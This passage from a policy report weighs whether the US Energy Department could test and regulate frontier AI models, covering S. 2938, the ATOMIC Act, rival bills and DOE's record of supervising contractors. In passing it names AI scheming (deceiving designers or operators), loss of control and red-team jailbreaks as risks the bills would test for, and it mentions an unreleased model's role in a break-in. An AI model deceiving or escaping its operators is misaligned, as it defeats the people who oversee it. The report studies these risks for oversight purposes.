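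This power covers only nuclear secrets, so even a frightening answer wouldn't give it to DOE if the model's danger lay in biology, hacking or escaping its operators' control. The president couldn't easily fill the gap by giving DOE a licensing role, because his own Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

Companies may still agree to be tested. Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary test by CAISI two or three weeks before release, and argue that no company wants it reported that it avoided a test and then caused a wave of cyberattacks. A voluntary test might also persuade Congress not to make testing compulsory. These are good reasons to expect most large developers to cooperate, but they will least influence a company that expects to fail the test.

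### What only Congress could add

Even lawyers who look for the widest use of existing law don't claim that it creates a licensing system for AI. LawAI surveyed powers across the government and concluded that full oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. A bill in Congress cites testimony from a 2023 Senate hearing that the government may lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

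Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier for an agency to rely on an old law for new powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a compulsory approval system for AI would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. A court would probably require a law that mentions AI testing, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does not.

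To deal with developers that refuse testing, Congress would have to require developers to submit certain models whether or not anyone suspected that a nuclear secret was involved. It would also have to let an agency delay a release until testing was finished, and set penalties for releasing the model anyway. If testers needed the weights, the law should give them access and protect the company's trade secrets.

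Congress would also have to let the agency move faster than regulators normally do. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. Together these could take 240 days, plus the time needed to write the rule and answer comments. Approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies could take even longer. Mark and Scher put this at up to 208 days, but the steps they list, including a final 60-day review, add up to 268. An agency could run some of these steps at the same time, but developers might still release several new models before a rule took effect. Congress can shorten or waive most of this procedure.

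The First Amendment would limit some new powers more than others. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a system in which companies need approval to release a model, if the criteria are clear and companies can challenge decisions. They think a law making AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for weapons research, would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, as Judge Warren found it had in 1979, and a paper on better training methods would usually pose a far less direct danger than a bomb design.

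## Bills that would give the department power to test frontier models

Two bills would let DOE examine a frontier model without first suspecting that it contained a nuclear secret. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers almost every danger from AI and would bar developers from releasing a model if they refuse to take part in DOE's tests. A House bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs covers only nuclear risks. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and most newer proposals in Congress would put another department in charge.

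### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) covers AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Lux, running at 35% of its peak 8-bit speed, would need about five and a half months for a training run of that size.

A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start such a training run, well before it has a product to sell. It must then take part in a DOE evaluation programme and provide whatever DOE requests for the tests, which could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training.

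DOE would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to set up the programme. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and their jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) would have to match or exceed those DOE expected people to use in practice. Much of the testing would be classified. Independent assessors would take part where feasible, and each developer would get a formal report on the risks.

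The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or run the system. It also covers serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. The laboratories have little experience with these last three harms, and questioning a model in a secure room can't measure its effect on jobs. The definition of loss of control is also very loose, covering any case in which a system deviates from its operators' rules. A chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator had set a limit of 200 would technically qualify. DOE would have to decide which incidents were serious for its estimates to be useful.

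The bill bars a developer from deploying a covered model unless the developer is taking part in the testing program and has supplied what DOE requested. The text has no approval step, although Reason described this as testing and approval. If DOE found that a model could help plan a biological attack, a developer that had cooperated fully could apparently still release it. The bill doesn't define participation, so DOE might argue that a developer hasn't participated until the tests are over. That reading would let DOE delay a release, but a court wouldn't have to accept it.

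In S. 2938, "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban on deployment doesn't cover internal use. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would have required OpenAI to take part in DOE's programme, but the ban wouldn't have stopped that test.

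The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office or agency needed. DOE would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have DOE gather the evidence for a regulator but leaves open whether DOE should be that regulator.

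### How much the fine would hurt

A developer that refused to take part, or released a model in spite of the ban, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Take a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, about the rate that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August 2026:

- Daily revenue: $65 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $178 million.
- Minimum fine as a share of daily revenue: $1 million ÷ $178 million ≈ 0.6%.

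The company would earn back the minimum fine in about eight minutes. If an untested model raised the company's revenue by 1%, the extra $1.8 million a day would more than cover the fine.

Obeying the ban would cost far more. If the new model would have brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, keeping it off the market would cost about $18 million a day. The ban is therefore the stronger threat, as long as companies obey it. But the penalty for breaking it is the same fine, and the bill doesn't mention court orders to halt a release. Companies might still comply, because a judge could set a fine well above the minimum, and a company that sells to banks and government agencies might not want to break a federal law in public. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be a more reliable deterrent.

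### The ATOMIC Act

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA, through the energy secretary, to establish a nuclear evaluation programme. Rep. Celeste Maloy introduced it as H.R. 9965 on 27 July 2026, with Rep. Sara Jacobs as cosponsor. It looks like a cut-down version of the Senate bill. DOE would run the programme for seven years, report to Congress within a year and update the report annually, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

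Deseret News lists five things that count as an "AI nuclear incident":

- A model generates information or help that would probably serve someone trying to acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material illegally.
- A model generates Restricted Data.
- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
- A foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gains unauthorised access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it.
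- A model schemes in connection with nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

NNSA's work with Anthropic prepares it well for the two items about what a model generates. The item on Restricted Data is also the clearest reason to choose NNSA. That experience would help less with scheming or loss of control, which testers might have to study by letting AI agents run a simulated nuclear plant.

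The two accounts of the bill differ on whom it covers. Deseret News reports that a developer would qualify by investing $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or by using 10²⁶ operations "per second", presumably a slip for the total used in training. Jacobs's office mentions only the $2 billion. If spending were the only test, a new company could train a very large model without being covered. An H100 chip running at 35% of its peak speed would take about 79 million hours to do 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $160 million, or 8% of the spending threshold.

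Taking part appears to be compulsory. Jacobs's office writes that covered developers "would provide" secure access and technical information, and Deseret News says they would have to comply. But neither account mentions a fine or a ban on release. Andrew Caprio, a legislative assistant to Maloy, told Deseret News that the arrangement is "a relationship with large developers" and wouldn't put guardrails on AI. If there is no penalty, a company could refuse while risking little beyond bad publicity.

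The bill would still be useful because it would give NNSA's existing tests a firmer basis than a presidential memorandum. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would then be less likely to interrupt them.

### Why the sponsors chose the Energy Department

Maloy's reason is that the laboratories already employ the world's leading nuclear security experts. That is a good argument for a nuclear bill.

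Hawley and Blumenthal argue in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* and Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* that AI companies need outside scrutiny. Blumenthal wanted "a federal entity" to provide it, but neither senator explains in either article why it should be DOE. The most likely reason is that their bill calls for classified testing, and DOE has cleared staff and classified computers. Another possible reason is that the 2024 Department of Energy AI Act had already outlined a risk programme there. Neither reason applies to the parts of the bill about jobs, competition and civil liberties.

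### Cost, delay, thresholds and weights

S. 2938 authorises no money. A team of 100 people, at an assumed $400,000 each including overheads, would cost $40 million a year, about an eighth of DOE's first round of Genesis awards. That is cheap for a national programme, and recruiting 100 suitable people with clearances in 90 days would probably be harder than funding them.

The largest developers could easily afford to cooperate, but smaller firms might struggle. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model also counts as a developer, so a ten-person start-up that adapted a large open-weight model could face a fine of $1 million a day. A spending threshold like the one in the ATOMIC Act would exempt such firms, but it would also exempt new developers that build frontier models cheaply.

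The objection closest to the White House's position is that testing could delay the release of new models. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Axios noted the administration's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. The bill sets no deadline for DOE to finish a test. Read literally, the bill lets a cooperating developer release its model without waiting for the result, so the missing deadline hardly matters. But if DOE insisted on finishing first, a month's delay would cost the developer $300 million in revenue on a model that would have earned $10 million a day. Congress could prevent this by letting the developer release the model after, say, 30 days, the time the Biden memorandum gave DOE for its initial tests.

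Caprio responded to worries about innovation by saying that the ATOMIC Act is only about finding out what a model can do, and that any argument about restrictions comes later. This is a fair reply to industry, but it will disappoint anyone who wants the government to stop a dangerous release.

The 10²⁶ threshold is simple, and a company can work out before training whether a model will cross it. But it will go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁶ in two years and no longer be covered. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it might be out of date before it took effect, because Congress would first have to enact a joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature.

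Small companies can also save computation by training on a larger model's answers. Caprio told Deseret News that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with American chatbots, and he predicted that testing the big developers would effectively test the small ones too. He is partly right, because a copy's dangerous knowledge may well come from the original. But the company making the copy can add its own data and leave out the original's safeguards, so a test of the original is weak evidence about the copy.

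Companies will probably find the demand for weights the hardest to accept. S. 2938 sets no security standard for DOE's copies and has no clause protecting trade secrets, whereas Jacobs's office promises strong protection for them under the ATOMIC Act. Every extra copy gives spies another target. But DOE doesn't have to take the weights every time. It could test a model on the developer's own computers, and when it needed a copy, it could store it on a closed machine, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's model on Venado.

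In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models and so has fuller access to them than the US government does. This is speculation, but if he is right, withholding the weights from DOE does very little to protect them.

### Bills that choose another body

| Bill | Lead body | Which models or developers | Main power | Position after the election |
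|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | DOE | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Bars release without taking part | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 |
| ATOMIC Act | NNSA | $2 billion invested over five years, or possibly 10²⁶ calculations | Tests for nuclear risk | Went to the House Science Committee in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Suspends development, release or internal use | Under revision |
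| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Over $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Orders a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | At least 10²⁵ calculations | Pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence | In committee in both chambers |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz proposal | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Makes companies responsible for reducing harms | Still a draft in September, with no later news |

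The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the order could cover a company's internal use of the model. The bill would therefore give Commerce two powers that S. 2938 lacks, to stop a model because of what testers found and to act before anyone releases it.

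The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, deals with emergencies. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or about 11% of daily revenue for the company in the earlier example. Homeland Security could also order milder measures, such as throttling a model's abilities, according to Lieu's office. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured tests, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether it would cover the Hugging Face break-in.

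The proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune covered systems until the new department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by hiring slowly. The new secretary would adjust the computation threshold every year, which is better than S. 2938's joint resolution.

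Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. WLRN, citing Politico's unnamed sources, reported in September that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

By December, the strongest proposals centered on Commerce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier bills: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in Commerce that could block dangerous models. Jacobs and Maloy, who wrote DOE's nuclear bill, the ATOMIC Act, are also behind the SAFE AI Act, along with Representative Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it less than four months after the ATOMIC Act.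 The two plans are compatible, since NNSA could test for nuclear risk while Commerce handled the rest, but Jacobs and Maloy chose Commerce over DOE for the wider job.

Anthropic's draft bill would exclude DOE more explicitly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Nuclear weapons aren't on that list, so even if a model produced a warhead design in NNSA's tests, that might not be grounds to stop its release. Anthropic would be subject to the law, which is a reason to be cautious about the limits it proposes.

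### Prospects after the November elections

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Lieu wants a vote on the kill switch before that date, and he will have more influence afterwards as chair of the House Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her main change would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one.

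Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat backed a testing bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, and overriding a veto from him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Hawley is one likely vote, but it would be hard to find ten more Republican senators for a bill that could keep American models off the market.

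The ATOMIC Act may be easier to pass because Congress could add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which normally covers NNSA's weapons programmes and which presidents rarely veto. In November, lawmakers were already trying to add restrictions on AI chip exports to the current bill. The Act's programme for testing AI models for nuclear risks would be a modest addition, since it requires no licence and carries no known fine.

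## How contractors run the laboratories, and the department's management record

If Congress told DOE to test frontier models, contractors' employees would do most of the testing, and a much smaller number of federal officials would check their work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised DOE's supervision of its contractors since 1990. Those criticisms and several security failures matter more here than GAO's best-known findings, which concern nuclear buildings that are late and over budget and are poor evidence about whether a laboratory can test an AI model.

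### How a laboratory contract works

Contractors run 16 of DOE's 17 laboratories under management and operating (M&O) contracts, and DOE runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. DOE sets each contractor-run laboratory's objectives and leaves the daily work to the contractor. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the University of California runs Berkeley Lab, and UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and a nonprofit research organisation, runs Oak Ridge. A computer scientist at Oak Ridge works for UT-Battelle and isn't a civil servant.

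Several of these contracts start with a five-year term, and the contractor can earn up to 15 more years by performing well. DOE then decides whether to extend the contract or invite other bidders. According to a list the Office of Science compiled some years ago, DOE had never opened Stanford University's 1962 contract for the SLAC accelerator laboratory to competition. In its 2016 report *Management and Operating Contracts*, GAO criticised DOE for not fully studying its own experience with alternatives, such as dividing a site's work among several contractors.

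DOE grades every contractor once a year. It grades the ten science laboratories on eight goals, including scientific results, research facilities and project management. It publishes the grades and uses them to set the contractor's fee and the length of its contract (Department of Energy, 2014). The grades may be less useful than they appear. According to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, GAO found that the information on cost control lacked detail and was of limited value when DOE decided whether to extend a contract.

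The fee gives contractors a reason to care about whatever DOE chooses to grade. In 2014, for example, NNSA reduced the Los Alamos contractor's fee after an improperly packed canister of nuclear waste exploded, according to GAO. But AI testing would probably be a small part of a laboratory's grade. If a contractor could earn $40 million a year and AI testing determined 5% of that, complete failure on AI testing would cost it only $2 million. DOE would also have to notice the failure first, and a problem that a test missed is much harder to notice than an exploded canister.

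Each laboratory also has a federal site office. Its manager is DOE's official contact with the contractor, and its staff help choose the contractor and administer the contract. These officials and their colleagues at headquarters have a lot to supervise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that NNSA requested $32.8 billion for the year and enough salary funding for 1,992 federal staff, or about $16.5 million of spending per employee. NNSA requested 35% more for weapons work than in the previous year but only 10% more for the account that pays its federal staff.

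### Why supporters defend the model

Supporters say M&O contracts help the laboratories recruit leading scientists. Contractors don't have to follow civil service pay scales or hiring procedures. This would help DOE compete for AI engineers, though it probably couldn't match salaries at the largest AI companies. DOE also says that relying on contractors lets it operate with a fraction of the federal staff it would otherwise need. A small staff is efficient when contractors perform well, but it leaves few officials who can recognize poor work.

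Supporters also value the laboratories' independence. The government classes them as federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term work for an agency and are supposed to give it objective advice. DOE reviews each centre at least once every five years and considers, among other things, whether it has stayed objective and independent.

The yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile is the best example of this independence. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992, so the weapons laboratories rely on simulations, smaller experiments and the inspection of ageing parts. Each year the directors of the three laboratories must report whether the warheads are still safe and reliable and whether any problem requires an explosive test. The law also requires each director to have a red team challenge the assessment. The energy secretary must pass the directors'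 reports to the president unchanged.

Judging an AI model would be similar in that the evidence is partly secret, the answer is uncertain, and officials may not want to hear it. Congress could use the same rule for AI and require DOE to pass on the laboratories' findings without editing them. The stockpile assessments have a weakness as a precedent, however. Nobody has checked them by exploding a warhead, so their long record shows that the laboratories can produce a careful judgement every year, but not how often those judgements are right.

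The Office of Science has a good record of managing its own building projects. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* recounts that in 2008 GAO credited some of this success to frequent peer reviews, in which outside experts examine a project while there is still time to correct it. In 2009, GAO took the office off its High-Risk List of the government activities most vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement. The department's exascale supercomputers are further evidence that contractors can finish a difficult technical project.

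### Overruns on nuclear construction

NNSA has been less successful. Its management of contracts and projects has been on the High-Risk List since the list began in 1990, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO 2025 high risk update cites progress for DOE nuclear cleanup* (2025). GAO removes an agency once the agency meets five criteria: leadership commitment, capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. In February 2025 NNSA fully met only the leadership criterion and partly met the other four.

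GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that NNSA's major projects under construction were $4.8 billion over budget in June 2025, up from $2.1 billion in 2023. Their delays added up to 30 years, compared with 9 in 2023. Two buildings in the Uranium Processing Facility, at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, account for most of both totals. But GAO also found that seven of the other 14 projects had gone, or were expected to go, more than 20% over their original budgets.

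NNSA began planning the Uranium Processing Facility in 2004 to replace four old buildings. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) gives the history of its estimates:

| Year | Estimated cost | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $1.1 billion | Replace four buildings |
| 2007 | $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion | Allow for higher labour costs and outside risks |
| 2010 | $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion | Still replace all four |
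| 2018 | $6.5 billion | Replace one building, with full operations by 2026 |
| 2024 | $10.35 billion | Full operations in 2034 |

The latest estimate is more than nine times the first and covers much less work. In 2012 NNSA decided to leave the work done in three of the buildings where it was, after the Army Corps of Engineers challenged the 2010 estimate. Because of the delay, NNSA has to keep using the fourth building, which dates from 1945 and doesn't meet modern nuclear safety codes for earthquakes or high winds. The contractor expects to spend about $463 million to keep it running safely until 2035.

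The programme to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, has had similar problems. Congress wants NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*. NNSA is planning a second plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Its upper estimate of the plant's cost has risen from $10.65 billion in 2021 to $25 billion now. GAO said in 2023 that NNSA had neither a full schedule nor an estimate of the total cost of the pit programme. In July 2026 GAO was still asking for the cost estimate, in its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

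NNSA's own review of the Uranium Processing Facility blamed poor work by the contractor, a shortage of workers and late notice of the overruns. The late notice is the most relevant to AI. It happened because officials didn't supervise the contractor closely enough and couldn't rely on the performance data it gave them. Congressional staff told ENR, a construction magazine, that NNSA's first estimates tend to be far too low. One of them doubted that the agency had enough expertise of its own to work out what such large projects would involve.

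NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency had issued "sweeping" objectives for changing its culture, management and accountability. Williams (2026) doesn't give results, but it would be early to expect any. GAO examined the plans for six of the 15 reforms in a previous effort and found that most fell short on setting goals and monitoring progress. DOE as a whole has carried out 73% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, close to the 77% across the government.

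### Less independent review

In March 2025 the energy secretary told DOE to rely less on the kind of review that had helped the Office of Science. He wanted to let laboratory directors approve the main stages of projects costing up to $300 million, and to require fewer independent reviews for projects of up to $1 billion. By March 2026 DOE had put the formal change to its rules on hold, but some offices had gone ahead with the changes anyway.

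The Office of Science gave laboratory directors control over 20 projects at nine laboratories. These directors work for the contractors, so a contractor's employee now decides whether its project is ready for the next stage. Officials told GAO that the directors were already reviewing the same documents and that a second federal approval duplicated the work. The office kept authority over eight projects, for reasons such as poor performance or nuclear hazards, and it can revoke the directors' authority.

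NNSA refused to make the same change. Its lawyers advised that approving these stages involves "inherently governmental functions", which only federal employees can perform. Two parts of DOE therefore disagree about whether a contractor may approve a building project. They would need to settle this before DOE let a contractor decide whether an AI model had passed a safety test.

GAO thinks the changes could save time but also let problems go unnoticed for longer. It is too soon to know the effect, and neither agency had decided how to measure it. Both have accepted GAO's recommendation to do so.

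### Security failures and reform panels

Congress has reorganised DOE over security before. In 1999, after reports that China had stolen American warhead designs, a panel of presidential advisers led by former senator Warren Rudman examined the weapons laboratories. The panel admired their science but found their security very poor, and concluded that DOE could not reform itself. Congress responded by creating NNSA, which opened in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the department.

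In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building where NNSA stores highly enriched uranium. DOE's inspector general found broken cameras and a slow response to alarms. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. The inspector general also criticised federal officials for relying too much on the contractor's own account of its security.

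Two outside panels then looked at how DOE supervises its contractors. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the first, which reported to Congress in 2014. The panel concluded that NNSA's semi-autonomous arrangement had failed and had blurred responsibility between NNSA and the rest of DOE. It also found that officials spent too much effort checking compliance with detailed rules. It wanted to return NNSA to the department under a secretary with clearer authority over it.

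A commission on all 17 laboratories reached a similar view in 2015. It valued the laboratories highly but thought DOE and its contractors had lost trust in each other. It recommended that DOE tell the laboratories what to achieve, let them work out how, and hold them accountable for the results.

These panels complained of too much supervision, while the inspector general had found too little at Y-12. Both criticisms can be right, because officials can spend their time checking hundreds of minor requirements and still not know that the cameras are broken. For AI testing, this is an argument for a few demanding checks by people who understand the subject.

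NNSA's history is also a warning about the separate, shielded organisation that Generous and colleagues want for AI work. A new agency inside DOE may still depend on the department's lawyers, budget staff and security rules, as Augustine and Mies found NNSA did.

More recent worries are about cyberattacks and insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access. In July 2025 hackers broke into NNSA through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft linked the wider campaign to Chinese groups. DOE said the attack had affected only a small number of its systems, and press reports said the hackers were not known to have taken classified information. Three months earlier, GAO (2025) had noted that DOE had revised its policies on cybersecurity and insider threats, but insider threats were still on GAO's list of priorities for the department.

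### Staff losses since 2025

NNSA dismissed some of its newer federal employees in February 2025 and reversed nearly all of the dismissals within days. Press reports put the number dismissed at more than 300, while DOE said it was fewer than 50. The agency had trouble reaching some of those it wanted back because it had already closed their work email accounts. In October, during a government shutdown, NNSA sent about 1,400 federal staff home without pay and kept fewer than 400 at work. The contractors' employees mostly kept working, so the laboratories had even less federal supervision than usual for a few weeks.

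Other parts of the department lost people permanently. DOE's nuclear cleanup office had 19 nuclear engineers at the end of fiscal year 2025, after 14 had left during the year, according to GAO. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations lost more than 80% of its staff in 2025. The people it lost included everyone it had hired to independently check the costs of large projects, according to NOTUS's *The Energy Department Is Failing to Meet Oversight Requirements, Congress' Watchdog Says*. Neither office would test AI models, but a department that let a whole team of independent checkers go in one year might do the same to a team that checked AI tests, unless Congress protected it by law.

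The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2024) lists taking a leadership role in AI among the department's challenges for fiscal year 2025. The report also covers pit production and radioactive waste.

### Which failures matter for AI security

The construction overruns are relevant mainly to building projects, and even there they are a weak guide to how DOE would manage an AI computing centre. GAO left NNSA's supercomputers out of its figures because they follow different rules, and racks of standard chips have little in common with a uranium processing plant. A secure building to house those chips, with its own power supply, would be closer to NNSA's usual projects. If DOE needed a new classified site for testing AI models, Congress should expect it to be late. Putting the computers in an existing secure building would be safer.

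The failure that matters most for AI testing is that NNSA found out too late what its contractor was doing. Suppose DOE pays a laboratory to test ten models a year and bases part of the fee on finishing each test within 30 days. The laboratory could meet this target by asking every model the same easy questions. A site office with no AI specialists would receive all ten reports on time and might give the contractor a high grade. A poor test is harder to notice than an unfinished building, and may go undetected until someone misuses the model.

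One remedy would be to adapt the Office of Science's peer reviews. Specialists from outside the laboratory could examine the questions before testing starts, and a second laboratory could repeat some of the tests. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on warheads. This would add time and cost, and each reviewer of a nuclear test would need a Q clearance, but discovering after a release that the original test was useless would cost much more.

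The security failures bear most directly on whether DOE can protect AI models. The activists got into Y-12 in 2012 despite strict rules of the kind DOE's advocates often cite. A company deciding whether to hand over its model weights should therefore ask how often DOE tests its defences and what it does about the faults it finds. The SharePoint attack is less worrying for the weights, because a laboratory can keep them on a closed machine such as Venado. Ordinary office networks could still hold test schedules, contracts and emails with developers, from which a spy could learn which model to target and when it will arrive.

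Verifying agreements depends on experienced staff, whom NNSA may find hard to keep. Members of Congress have asked about cuts to its nonproliferation budget and staff. The proposed 2027 budget cuts the programme that secures nuclear material around the world by 26%, which NNSA explains partly by money left over from 2026. The two programmes closest to AI verification, which cover arms control and research on detecting weapons work, would each get about 1% more. So far, the budget threatens these skills less than losing experienced staff would.

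The record counts most against making DOE a regulator. DOE pays its contractors, owns their buildings and can replace them, yet it has often been slow to learn what they are doing wrong. It would have none of those advantages over an AI company. If NNSA's lawyers are right that only a federal official can approve the next stage of a building project, then surely only a federal official could stop a company from releasing a model. The laboratories' experts could advise, but someone on the much smaller federal staff would have to decide.

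The work would require few officials. If ten developers each released four models a year, and two federal reviewers spent a month on each model, the reviews would take 80 staff-months a year, or about seven full-time people. The difficulty would be finding seven people who know enough about AI to disagree with both the company and the laboratory, and who will stay in a federal job.

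## Whether a department that promotes AI can also police it

A reviewer who thought a model was dangerous might have to disagree with the Energy Department. Suppose NNSA finds that a developer's newest model gives real help with making a weapon component, but hundreds of Genesis research teams already use the model and the developer is about to move into a data centre on DOE land. The energy secretary would have to weigh the testers' warning against two projects that the president expects him to deliver.

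Officials in this example could ignore the warning and sincerely think they are being fair. They could ask for one more test, or decide that an ambiguous answer is harmless. DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Partly for that reason, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the licensing of power plants to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

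### What the department and the companies exchange

DOE relies on AI companies for computers, models and engineers. Even for Lux and Discovery, two supercomputers that DOE hosts, the companies provide the machines and the capital, according to The Star's *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025).

When DOE signed its first Genesis agreements, Anthropic offered its Claude models and a dedicated engineering team to build AI agents for the laboratories (EnergyNow, 2025). OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with separate agreements to follow for particular projects. Companies have promised Genesis $2.5 billion, more than five times what a Senate draft would allow the mission for 2027, though they may spread their contributions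 over several years.

In return, the companies get the laboratories' expertise. According to OpenAI, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tested frontier models on problems from their fields and gave structured feedback for improving them. Harriet Kung, then acting director of the Office of Science, told GovCIO Media & Research in *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that she also wanted to give companies well-organised data for training new models. Working this closely with developers would teach DOE a lot about their models. But if DOE's data made a model better at chemistry, DOE would later be assessing a danger it had helped create.

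OpenAI and Los Alamos have already jointly developed evaluations of how scientists can safely use AI in a biology laboratory. OpenAI's help probably makes these tests more realistic, but it also means OpenAI knows what is in them. The Genesis consortium, whose members include OpenAI and xAI, has a working group on developing and validating models, according to slides from the Department of Energy (2026). "Validating" probably means checking that a model gets the science right, so the conflict of interest is small for now. It would grow if the department asked the same group for advice on testing for dangerous capabilities.

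Even finding neutral reviewers may be difficult. When DOE invited proposals for Genesis grants, it also advertised for reviewers. Lockwood thinks it did so because nearly everyone who would normally review such proposals was applying. He adds that applicants practically had to include a company, which had to sign a binding letter of commitment.

### Federal land for data centres

DOE is also becoming a landlord to the AI industry. In March 2026 it announced that a SoftBank company planned a 10-gigawatt data centre at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026)). SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors. In July DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, with more than $100 billion of private money for the data centre and its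 power supply. That campus would have almost twice the power capacity of Colossus 2.

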